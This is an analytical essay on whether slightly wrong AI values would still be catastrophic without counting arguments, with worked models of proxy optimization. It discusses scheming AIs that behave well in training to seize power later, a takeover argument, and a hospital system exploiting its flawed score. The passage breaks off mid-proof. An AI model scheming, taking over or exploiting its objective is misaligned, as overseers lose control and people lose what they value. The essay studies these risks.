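# Are slightly wrong values still catastrophic without the counting argument?

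## The complexity-of-value argument and its two steps

The complexity-of-value argument, one of the older arguments for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI, is that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would produce a future people would consider worthless unless its makers gave it almost exactly the right goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and one of the founders of AI alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want), developed the argument in blog posts from 2007 onward and restated it for academic readers in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). In this argument, the catastrophe comes from an AI very effectively pursuing a goal that differs from what people care about, not from malice.

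A *value function* is a rule that assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. The *true value function* is the one people are treated as having in this argument, although nobody has written it down. A *proxy* is a value function that resembles the true one and that an agent optimizes instead. For example, a hospital manager who wants healthy patients might reward short waiting times. A *near miss* is a proxy that differs only slightly from the true value function. This definition presupposes some way to measure the difference.

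To optimize is to shift the world toward the states that a value function ranks highest. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, from the small alignment group Dovetail Research, makes this definition exact. It starts with a probability for every state of the world. An agent with no optimization power does not change those probabilities. As the agent's power grows, the average value of the outcome, measured by its own value function, rises. In the limit, nearly all the probability is on states at or near the top of its ranking.

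### The premises

In numbered form the argument runs:

1. Human values have many parts, and the parts do not reduce to one another.
2. Of all the goals an AI could have, very few contain all of those parts.
3. An AI's goals will therefore probably miss.
4. If a powerful agent strongly optimizes goals that miss, even slightly, almost nothing of worth remains.
5. So a powerful AI will probably leave almost nothing of worth.

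The move from 2 to 3 is the *volume step*. Acceptable goals fill a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so an AI's goals will probably fall outside that part. This is a *counting argument*, an inference from "there are more Xs than Ys" to "an X is more likely", and critics have attacked it as one. Premise 4, the *fragility step*, is a claim about what would happen if an AI strongly optimized slightly wrong values. It does not include an estimate of how likely wrong values are.

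A person can accept either step without the other. They might think that training aims an AI's goals quite well, which makes the number of possible bad goals irrelevant, but that the small remaining errors would still be fatal. Or they might think that a broad range of goals would be safe, but that developers aim so badly they will miss even that range. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out this second combination in *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), an essay that separates several roles for fragility. He suspects that many people would now rather argue for AI risk this way, from poor aim alone.

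The steps are not fully independent, though. How large a region of goals counts as acceptable depends on how much value a near miss loses. If near misses kept most of the value, the acceptable region would take in the whole neighborhood of the true value function, and premise 2 would be weaker. Carlsmith makes a related point about the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have practically any goal. Taken alone, that thesis gives little reason to worry: guns can shoot at many different targets, and people still manage to aim them. In his reading, something like fragility usually fills the gap, by making the good-enough targets narrow. So fragility supports the argument in two places, directly at premise 4 and indirectly at premise 2. Dropping the count leaves the fragility step standing, whereas dropping fragility would also damage the count. (It might not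 destroy it. Even a generous neighborhood around human values could be a small part of all possible goals.)

### Yudkowsky's essay

The best-known statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). It argues that any future will be close to worthless unless the goals steering it carry a "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

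Yudkowsky is answering someone with cosmopolitan sympathies, who imagines a galaxy of strange minds that find great value in their own goals and sees no reason to impose human tastes on it. He agrees that such a galaxy would be wonderful, but he thinks it would come about only if something in the world were steering toward it, and that only minds with values inherited from humans would do so. He thinks a future shaped by other values would, with very high probability, be dull. He admits that he mostly states this conclusion without repeating the defense of it, which he says takes up three quarters of his earlier posts.

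He does give three examples, each a mind with nearly the full set of human values and one part missing.

The mind in the first example lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky explains why in a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*. Any agent has to divide its effort between looking for better options and using the best one it has found. As further search yields less and less improvement, an efficient agent searches less and repeats more. Humans object to that because they want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. An agent without that desire has no reason to vary what it does once variation stops leading to better options.

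In the second example, the mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It keeps feeling that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. In the third example, an agent values actually doing such things but places no value on subjective experience, so it fills the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky is less sure that this one is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

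These cases are vivid and, granting the setup, persuasive. But as the AI researcher Katja Grace noticed in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), the written-down values in the stock examples leave something out entirely. None of the examples involves a mind that dislikes repetition a little less than humans do, or that draws the line between real and illusory friendship in a slightly different place. "Nearly all of human value" can describe values with something missing or values that are slightly off, but the examples cover only omissions.

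"Not every single blow will shatter all value," Yudkowsky writes, adding that more than one possible blow will. Strictly read, his examples support the claim that *some* small changes ruin everything, but the essay's opening thesis is about *any* future without detailed inheritance from human values. That thesis requires a further claim, either that most small errors are ruinous or that the errors an AI would actually make are.

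A remark in the boredom essay also supports the idea that some differences in values are tolerable. Yudkowsky says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few values, humans might want to be friends with it. Such aliens could differ from humans in many other ways. So on his view, a large difference in values can do relatively little harm and a small one can destroy nearly all of the future's value, depending on which values differ.

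*Value is Fragile* uses both steps of the argument without marking the shift between them. The three examples are about near misses, in which Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind with "almost the whole specification of human value". A few paragraphs later he considers the reply that any intelligent mind would come to dislike repetition, since boredom evolved because it was useful. He answers that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeatedly exploit the best option found. (An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average value.) This claim is about all possible minds, most of which have values far from human ones. By the end of the essay, the standard image is a universe tiled with paperclips, which is far from a near miss.

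The "vast majority" claim responds to the hope that an AI would develop human-like boredom without anyone designing it in, so it belongs with premises 2 and 3. The boredom example doesn't depend on this claim. The example supposes a powerful mind that has everything except boredom, and the endless replay follows from how that mind optimizes, however common or rare such minds are among all possible minds.

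### Complexity and fragility

The argument's name can lead readers to confuse complexity with fragility. Complexity is how much information it takes to specify human values, while fragility is how much is lost when the specification contains a small error.

The usual measure of complexity here is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces something exactly. In his wiki article *Complexity of value*, last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky splits the claim that human values are complex in this sense into two parts. The first is that they consist of many independent facts. He cites the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and argues that few of these reduce to the others. For example, freedom often makes people happier,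 but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would find more direct methods, such as creating many brains set to maximum happiness.

The other part is that no principle compresses all these facts into something short. His main reason for expecting this is itself a kind of counting argument: most long strings of data have no short description, so we should expect human values to have none either.

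In an earlier essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he describes someone who wishes to get their mother out of a burning building and has to keep adding clauses to rule out bad ways of granting the wish, such as exploding the building, making the walls crumble so that there is no longer a building to be inside, or waiting for a rescue worker to carry out her body. The list of clauses seems endless, which is evidence that people find it hard to write their values down. How bad the outcome would be with a nearly complete list is a question about fragility, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate proposition in the 2016 article. He suggests that if an exact specification is 1,000 bytes long, an AI built with only 950 of those bytes may produce 0% of the value rather than the 95% one might have hoped for.

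*Complexity of value*, an older wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, makes the same point with a telephone number. Dialing nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend. The comparison shows only that the share of a specification you get right need not equal the share of the benefit you receive.

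The telephone-number analogy is weak evidence about values. Telephone numbers are arbitrary labels, so people with neighboring numbers need not be similar, but two slightly different value functions will agree about many states of the world. Every digit is critical, whereas Yudkowsky allows that some values could be missing without ruin. Futures can also be better or worse by degrees, while a call either reaches your friend or fails. Dialing a number involves no optimization. And a ten-digit number holds only about 33 bits of information, so the analogy at most illustrates fragility without complexity.

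Values can also be complex but hardly fragile, even under unlimited optimization. Suppose a value function consists of a thousand yes-or-no questions about the world, with the good answer to each chosen by a coin flip. Very probably, no description much shorter than the full list of answers will reproduce it, so by the Kolmogorov standard it is about as complex as something of its size can be. Let the value of a state be the fraction of questions on which the world has the good answer, and suppose an agent can settle each question without affecting the others. If a perfect optimizer is given a proxy with ten of the thousand answers wrong, it gets the other 990 right, and the world ends up with 99% of the possible value.

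If a state is instead worth 1 when all thousand answers are good and 0 otherwise, the optimizer produces a state worth 0, even though the list of answers and the proxy's ten errors are the same. Only the way the parts combine has changed. Yudkowsky's 950-byte AI gets 0% because he is picturing something like this second rule, in which a conscious observer (his example of the missing piece) is a precondition for everything else having worth. That is plausible for consciousness but much less plausible for adventure or a good reputation.

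Grace offers a more realistic example of something complex but not fragile. If someone described a human face in writing and forgot to mention nostrils, a face made from that description would be wrong. A machine-learning system trained on examples also learns faces imperfectly, yet most of the faces it generates look very much like faces. She guesses that values learned this way would still be somewhat off, but would come much closer to preserving what matters than values someone tried to write out. The analogy supports her on complexity, since a system can evidently learn something that nobody could specify by hand. It supports her less on fragility, because generating a typical face is a less demanding test than searching every possible image for the one the system scores as most facelike.

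The Dovetail researchers give an example of values that are both simple and fragile. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The human value function is a table of four numbers: 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns (which slows it down), and 0 if both turn and crash. The AI's table has the same first three entries but assigns 1.0 to the crash, so under strong optimization the AI makes the trains crash.

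How much human value is lost to the same wrong entry depends on how strong the optimization is. One optimizer the researchers consider, the Boltzmann optimizer, weights each state by an exponential function of optimization power times value. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.50 at zero power, 0.49 at power 1, 0.26 at power 10 and less than 0.01 at power 50.

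Whether this AI's values are only slightly wrong depends on how one measures the error. Three of the four entries are correct, but the fourth is wrong by as much as the scale permits. An error of 0.05 in that entry would have changed nothing.

### Carlsmith's general definition

The railway case applies whether or not the true values are human, and Carlsmith's definition is equally general. He defines *value fragility* as the claim that, if agents A and B have slightly different values, we should expect by default that a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be quite low in value according to B's. His first version concerns the values each agent would endorse after ideal reflection. He then suggests a revision that drops reflection and applies to any two value systems that differ at least slightly, because an AI that optimizes hard for paperclips is a problem whether or not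 it would have preferred staples after reflection.

This wording separates fragility from the claim, easily confused with it, that agents who start with slightly different preferences will still disagree after reflecting. Carlsmith's best guess is that this claim is false, at least for small variations on a single person. If so, many small differences would disappear before anyone optimized for them, and fragility concerns the ones that remain.

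If "slightly different" holds in both directions, the general form also implies that an AI with nearly human values should be as unhappy with a future optimized by humans as humans would be with one optimized by the AI. Without further assumptions, the same would be true of two people whose considered values differ a little. Carlsmith finds that hard to believe. When he tries to imagine the optimal futures of various other humans, he would not be surprised to find them pretty great.

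Fragility does not hold for every pair of value systems, and Carlsmith gives counterexamples. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist will be fully satisfied by the future that a paperclip maximizer creates. The maximizer may get very little from a world run by the first agent, so fragility can hold in one direction but not the other. If agent A gives some weight to how well things go by agent B's values, B may do reasonably well in a future that A controls. And someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips, because it contains no suffering.

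The remaining claim is about what to expect by default, and Carlsmith does not try to settle it. He thinks people's confidence in fragility tends to come from examples like Yudkowsky's and from an abstract argument that a proxy and the true value function diverge under extreme optimization. He thinks neither is enough, in its current form, for us to know when fragility should apply.

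## What the criticism of counting arguments removes

Most of the published criticism of counting arguments is about scheming. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well during training to gain power later, for goals of its own. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (February 2024), attacked an argument for expecting schemers that Carlsmith set out in his report *Scheming AIs*. The argument is that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. So among the possible AIs that would do well in training, there are more schemers than non-schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

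The volume step relies on the same inference from numbers to likelihood, with "unacceptable goals" in place of "schemers". If Belrose and Pope are right about scheming, the volume step fails too, but we still have to see how much of the larger argument fails with it.

### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope apply the same inference to whether neural networks *overfit*, a question that experiments have already answered. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Only fairly specific functions do well on new examples, while a function that overfits can do almost anything on them. So more functions overfit, and by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one of them.

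The criticism of counting arguments uses the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are roughly 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and the share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The trained networks do generalize to new problems, whereas training that picked one of these functions at random would essentially never find one that can add. Wider networks also usually do better on new examples, although the count implies that larger networks should do worse because they can represent more functions.

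Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team trained networks with an added reward for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks had near-perfect accuracy in training but scored less than 53% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good one in *parameter space*, the space of all possible settings of a network's adjustable numbers, but ordinary training doesn't end up at them.

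I think this refutes the plain form of the inference. The fact that most candidates have some property doesn't make training likely to select one that has it.

### What the count assumes

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that you should give every outcome the same probability if you have no reason to favor any of them. It works for dice because people make dice so that each side is equally likely. Elsewhere, the probabilities depend on how you divide up the outcomes.

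They cite Bertrand's paradox, a standard illustration. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the problem favors one method.

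Counting goals has the same problem. You could count functions from world states to numbers, sentences that describe a goal, or parameter settings that make a network act on a goal. Acceptable goals may make up a different share of each.

Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming is very unlikely to emerge spontaneously, with a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate doesn't apply to slightly wrong values, because removing an argument for a claim doesn't make the claim improbable, and their other reasons for thinking scheming unlikely are specific to scheming. For example, they point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically on a subtle cue that it could now get away with misbehaving. This isn't a reason to doubt that an AI would have slightly wrong values, since it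 could have them without changing its behavior in that way.

A week later the AI researcher Alex Turner published a related memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which he had written after reading a draft of their post. Turner argues that the usual argument counts the wrong things, because training searches over parameter settings and many settings can implement the same function. Repairing the argument would require estimating how much of parameter space leads to scheming, and he doubts that anyone understands networks well enough to do that.

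His conclusion covers only models that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. He thinks counting arguments give approximately no evidence that such a model will become a schemer. He sets aside AIs that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and one danger he does worry about is people turning models into agents for large-scale projects. He also says he is not offering a positive argument that alignment is easy. So one could accept the whole memo and still expect catastrophe from a deliberately built agent with slightly wrong goals.

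### Replies from defenders of counting

According to a reply under Turner's memo, the people associated with counting arguments, such as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, meant something closer to counting programs than counting functions. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule that takes up 100 bits leaves 900 free, and since the free bits can take any values, 2^900 different programs implement the rule. A table that memorizes the training examples might take up 600 bits, which leaves 2^400 programs. The general rule is then 2^500 times more common than the table. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalize, so the overfitting parallel does not refute this version of the counting argument.

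Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Belrose and Pope's post that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. He thinks the corrected count still favors bad goals, because a specification that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in memory is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness, and those bits could encode almost any goal.

Another commenter objects that once simplicity sets the weights, it's unclear what counting adds. If someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads, almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong. It would be silly to infer that a guess based on the flips will be far off. You can be confident that the true bias is close to 0.6. (Close, though, is all you get. The flips put the bias within about three percentage points of 0.6, and they give hardly any reason to think it is exactly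 0.6.)

Carlsmith distinguishes the *strict* counting argument, which moves directly from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer", from the more modest *hazy* counting argument he relies on. The hazy version is that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope reply that someone could have made the same argument about overfitting and been wrong.

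Carlsmith accepts that, but doesn't think it would have been unreasonable to say so before the evidence came in. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, Chinese food is a good guess. You then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Counting venues would have led you to the wrong guess about his leisure, but you still know little about where he ate. Carlsmith agrees that real evidence about Bob's tastes would quickly outweigh the number of restaurants, and that counting arguments would matter much less if there were similar evidence about training.

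I think this leaves the hazy argument as a reasonable starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about how training works. But it can't justify the confidence that the volume step requires, because people do know something about training, and some of what they know suggests that training finds intended patterns fairly well.

### From scheming to values

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges applies the criticism directly to values, arguing that a counting argument is the core of the case for inevitable doom made by Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded. According to one passage Gyges quotes, a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because nearly all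 possible proteins are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. Similarly, developers train AIs on data that mostly comes from people and build each system by changing earlier ones.

This is a fair criticism of the volume step. But Gyges also claims that people who are sure of doom have no real idea why they expect it, unless their reason is the counting argument. Here Gyges overlooks the fragility step, which Yudkowsky's boredom example supports without any counting.

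To separate the two steps exactly, let *d* be the size of the error in an AI's values, from 0 for exactly right to 1 for as wrong as they can be. Let P(d) be the probability that training yields an error of size d. Let L(d) be the loss at that size, meaning the share of attainable value that disappears when a strong optimizer acts on values with that error. The expected loss is the average of L weighted by P:

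expected loss = Σ P(d) × L(d)

The volume step is the claim that P puts nearly all the probability on large errors. The criticisms above give reasons to doubt this, and some evidence that training moves probability toward small errors. The fragility step is the claim that L is already high when d is small, which doesn't involve the number of possible goals.

How much the criticism helps therefore depends on the shape of L. The table gives the expected loss for three invented shapes, assuming for simplicity that training always produces an error of the same size.

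| Loss at error size d | Every error is 0.9 | Every error is 0.05 | Every error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for any error above zero | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 − e^(−50d), a steep rise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| d, in proportion to the error | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the top row, moving all the probability from large errors to an error of 0.05 doesn't lower the loss, because only probability at exactly zero would. In the bottom row, the same move cuts the loss from 0.90 to 0.05, so someone persuaded by the critics should stop worrying about most of the original argument. In the middle row, values that are 95% right still lose nearly everything, but further improvements in training reduce the loss substantially.

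The split is less clean than it looks in the formula. L depends on how hard the agent optimizes, and errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. In the railway example, a small error in the value of a crash would have changed nothing, but a small error in a closer comparison could change which outcome the AI picks. So L(d) has to be an average over the different errors of size d, weighted by how likely each one is. Treating them all as equally likely would rely on indifference again, this time inside L. A defender of fragility needs to show that nearly all small errors are ruinous, or that training tends to produce the ruinous ones.

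### Where the critics do touch on loss

Some of the critics' material bears on L as well as P. Gyges remarks that most things that work are similar to other things that work. The human proteins for detecting red and green light are about 96% the same, and both do their job. This is some evidence that small changes need not destroy function, and if value functions were like that, near misses would mostly be fine. But it isn't evidence about what happens under strong optimization. Evolution tests each variant in a living animal and discards the failures, whereas a powerful agent would be given one variant of a value function and left to search for the most extreme way to satisfy it.

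An example in Belrose and Pope's post supports the opposite conclusion. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that even with an enormous number of plans to choose from, the system would pick plans that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't, they say, pick one that involves blackmailing the hospital to cancel all future surgery.

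This is quite a good argument that a simple objective inside a system need not lead to scheming. But the outcome is a total loss for a patient who needs surgery. The system optimized a score that may have tracked good care well enough across ordinary plans, and the search found a plan for which the score didn't. The paper's own example thus has the structure that the fragility step describes, on a small scale and without any attempt to seize power.

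The example is part of a broader argument that goals are descriptions people give to patterns in an AI's behavior, rather than separate parts that drive the behavior. If that is true of future systems, it could also be a problem for the fragility step, since an AI that is only loosely goal-directed may never optimize its values very hard. This objection is independent of the one about counting.

### Why the dependence runs one way

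The size of the target of acceptable goals depends on L, and the curves in the table show how much. Suppose people would accept losing up to a tenth of the attainable value. If loss is proportional to error, every error up to 0.1 is acceptable. With the steep curve in the table, the limit is about 0.002. If any error loses 95% of that value, the only acceptable value function is the true one. The definition of L doesn't refer to P, so the volume step depends on the fragility step, but not the reverse.

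Even a generous target can be a tiny part of a large space. Suppose value functions vary along 100 independent dimensions and fill a ball of radius 1 around the true one. The region within 0.1 of the center then takes up 0.1^100 of the volume, or one part in 10^100. Acceptable goals can therefore be astronomically rare even if value is not fragile. The overfitting parallel shows that this kind of rarity is a poor guide. The useful comparison is between the size of the target and the typical size of the errors that training leaves. If those errors are around 0.05, a target of radius 0.1 is easy to hit, however little of the space it fills, while one of radius 0.002 is hard to hit. The target is small relative to these errors only if near misses are unacceptable.

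### The argument without volume

In 2025 Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, wrote out a version of the argument that has no premise about the size of goal space. He presents it as the more general argument in the background of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Anything like current techniques will produce AIs whose motivations aren't exactly right.
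2. What an AI with such motivations most wants is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI with such motivations will be able to take over the world and optimize hard for what it wants.
4. So if people build superintelligent AIs this way, those AIs will create a basically worthless world.

The second premise is the fragility step. In this essay, Carlsmith grants it for AIs that care about long-term outcomes, unless their values give non-trivial weight to something exactly right. He disputes that developers need to build such AIs, and would rather they aimed for ones that safely follow instructions.

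Premise 1 has replaced the volume step, and it needs much less support. "Not exactly right" excludes only a single point, d = 0. An AI will probably miss that point under any distribution over goals, whether uniform or concentrated tightly around the true values, as long as the distribution doesn't put a large probability on the point itself. Similarly, after 1,000 flips of the coin you can estimate its bias to within about three percentage points, and after 100,000 to within about a third of a point, but you would still be surprised if your estimate were right to the tenth decimal place. Premise 1 is compatible with evidence that training works well, and with the critics' own evidence. The ordinary network in the Goldstein experiment scored 98.5%, and Belrose and Pope describe what networks learn as generalizing "albeit imperfectly".

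Exact hits do happen, though. A network could learn precisely the right rule for addition, because the rule is short and training appears to favor simple rules. A defender of premise 1 therefore has to argue that human values are different, and the complexity of value can support this without any sampling from goal space. If human values consist of many independent parts, no short rule will capture them exactly, and training would have to get each part right from examples. Yudkowsky's list of things people value for their own sake is some support for the claim that values have many independent parts. His argument from the scarcity of short descriptions is itself a count, so a defender who wants to avoid counting should leave it out.

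Errors in the training signal also support premise 1. Developers train AIs on human writing and judgments because they don't have the true value function. This data contains mistakes, and an AI that learned to match it perfectly would learn the mistakes too.

On the other side, Carlsmith points out that current AIs learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, from large amounts of human writing, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the AIs want. Evolution couldn't shape human motivation around the concept of reproductive fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motivations will be strange, but he criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for tending to base this conclusion on the general worry that too many functions fit a limited set of data. The same worry would predict that machine learning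 generalizes poorly, when it often generalizes well.

Premise 1 is easy to defend because it claims only that an AI's values will not be exactly right. But this makes it harder to defend premise 2, which then has to hold for whatever errors training leaves, however small. In terms of the table, L has to be high for all but the tiniest errors. A defender who doubts that could strengthen premise 1 to say that the errors will be large, and would then need only a weaker premise 2. But that would again be a claim about P, and would need evidence about what training produces.

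## What it means for values to be slightly wrong

Calling something fragile means that a small change in one thing produces a large change in another, so the claim is unclear until you specify which changes count as small. A bridge can withstand heavy traffic but be very sensitive to wind at a particular speed. Similarly, human values might survive a small error in the worth of every possible state of the world, but not a large error in the worth of a single state. Two people who disagree about whether value is fragile may just have different errors in mind.

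We assume for now that the agent optimizes without limit and nobody corrects it, to isolate the effect of how we measure the size of an error, *d*. The loss curve L(d) then depends on which measure we choose.

Measuring how much two value functions differ requires a common scale, because doubling every number in a value function doesn't change how an agent that optimizes it behaves. Both value functions here therefore run from 0, for the worst imaginable state, to 1, for the best. Even on this scale, a large difference can be harmless. A proxy that gives every state half its true value can be off by as much as 0.5, yet optimizing it leads to the same best state. Fragility, however, is about whether a small difference can cause a large loss.

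### Close everywhere

One strict measure is the largest difference between the proxy and the true value function at any state. Call the true value function f and the proxy g, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. Let x be the state with the highest true value, and y the state with the highest proxy value, which is where a perfect optimizer of the proxy ends up. Then:

1. f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε, because the proxy overvalues y by at most ε.
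2. g(y) ≥ g(x), because no state has a higher proxy value than y.
3. g(x) ≥ f(x) − ε, because the proxy undervalues x by at most ε.

Together these give f(y) ≥ f(x) − 2ε, so the *regret*, the true value lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the true value function, is at most 2ε. An unlimited optimizer loses at most 0.02 if the proxy is never off by more than 0.01, and at most 0.10 if it is never off by more than 0.05. If the error can reach 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the whole scale, so it allows any loss.

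The loss can reach the full bound of 2ε. If two states are truly worth 0.90 and 0.80, a proxy with an ε of 0.05 can value both at 0.85, and an optimizer that then picks the worse state loses 0.10. But the proof doesn't depend on how many states there are or how well the agent searches them. When error is measured this way, slightly wrong values lead to slightly worse outcomes, and the fragility step is false.

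However, ε has to be small compared with the range of value among the futures the agent could bring about, not only among those we can imagine. If all the achievable futures have values between 0.50 and 0.52, a loss of 0.02 is everything at stake.

The two value functions built from a thousand yes-or-no questions give very different results by this measure. When a state's value is the fraction of questions with the good answer, a proxy with ten wrong answers is never off by more than 0.01. The bound allows a loss of 0.02, and the actual loss is 0.01. When a state is worth 1 only if all thousand answers are good, and 0 otherwise, the same ten mistakes make the proxy off by 1 at two states, because it gives 0 to the one perfect state and 1 to the state that matches the faulty list. This proxy describes what people want almost correctly, yet its largest error is as large as possible.

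Yudkowsky's mind without boredom also ranks at least one outcome very wrongly. It puts the endless replay of one experience near the top, where people would put it near the bottom. Its values might still closely match human values in everyday situations, where nobody can replay an experience for billions of years. So they could be close to human values in what they include, and perhaps in how they rank everyday options, without being close everywhere.

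The proof of the 2ε bound needs the proxy to be close to the true values at only two states. The regret is at most the amount by which the proxy undervalues the truly best state, plus the amount by which it overvalues its own top state. A proxy could therefore greatly undervalue almost every state and still be safe, provided it never overvalues a state by much and is roughly accurate for at least one excellent state. Overvaluing is more dangerous than undervaluing because an agent searching for the highest proxy value will tend to find overvalued states, however rare they are.

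### Close on average

Nobody can inspect every state of the world, so a more realistic test would sample some states and check how often the proxy agrees with the true value function. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026), the source of the railway example, models researchers who can guarantee that an AI's value function passes such a test, and who then deploy the AI to optimize the world. It asks whether a catastrophic value function could pass.

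An *optimizer* in their model is any rule for shifting probability that fits Dovetail's definition of optimization. Under that definition, as the agent's power grows without limit, the average value of the outcome, by the agent's own value function, must approach the maximum, and the probability of ending up above any given level short of the maximum must approach 1. These two requirements are equivalent if value has a ceiling and a floor, as it does in all the paper's theorems. Otherwise, one can hold without the other. For example, if value had no ceiling, an agent could keep raising the average by accepting a near-certainty of a worthless outcome in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormously valuable one.

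A value function is *η-catastrophic* if, for any starting probabilities and any optimizer the agent uses, the average true value ends up no higher than η as power grows without limit. If η is the lowest true value of any state, the value function is *catastrophic*.

This definition is demanding because it requires every optimizer to lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the railway AI gave a value of 0.9 both to the crash and to the setting where both trains go straight. One optimizer would choose the safe setting, another would choose the crash, and a third would divide the probability between them. By the definition, this AI isn't even partially catastrophic, although it might well crash the trains.

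For a finite world, Cross and colleagues measure error by the share of states at which the proxy and the true value function differ at all. If people don't regard any state as perfect, so that no state has a true value of 1, then a test that allows even one wrong state allows a catastrophic proxy. This proxy matches the true value function everywhere except at the worst state, which it gives a value of 1. A test strict enough to exclude it would accept only the true value function.

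The railway has four settings, so a test that allows a quarter of the states to be wrong is already too lax. The table compares the paper's catastrophic proxy with an invented one whose entries are all slightly wrong.

| Setting | True value | One entry wrong | Every entry wrong by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
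| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Share of entries wrong | none | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| Largest error | none | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| True value after optimization | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The proxy in the last column gets every entry wrong, but optimizing it only slows a train down. Judging the two proxies by their largest error ranks them correctly. To rate the crash highest, a proxy has to close the gap of 0.9 between the crash and the best setting. It can overvalue the crash, undervalue the best setting, or do both, but at least one of these errors must be 0.45 or more.

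A test based on the share of errors becomes even less useful as the number of switches grows. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so a single disastrous entry is less than a millionth of the table.

The result is milder if people regard some states as perfect. If the true value function takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must then get every perfect state wrong, and at least one other state as well. With 99 perfect states out of 1,000, it needs at least 100 errors, or 10% of the states. Every perfect state must be wrong because any that the proxy still values at 1 stays at the top of its ranking, so some optimizer would settle there.

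A proxy with just one error can still lead to a terrible outcome. If the error gives a terrible state a value of 1, that state ties with the 99 perfect ones. Some optimizers would then choose it, but the definition of catastrophe doesn't count them. The tie also exists only because the scale stops at 1. If the proxy could give the terrible state 1.1, a single error would again be enough for catastrophe.

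### The thin spike

The paper's continuous model allows small errors everywhere as well as large errors in a few places. A state of the world is a point in an n-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. Value functions vary continuously and reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The researchers draw states from some probability density, and a proxy passes if the probability of finding a difference larger than α between it and the true value function is below β. The paper proves that for every true value function, and for any α and β between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

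The proof constructs one:

1. Start with the true value function and trim its highest and lowest values by less than α, so that it no longer reaches 0 or 1.
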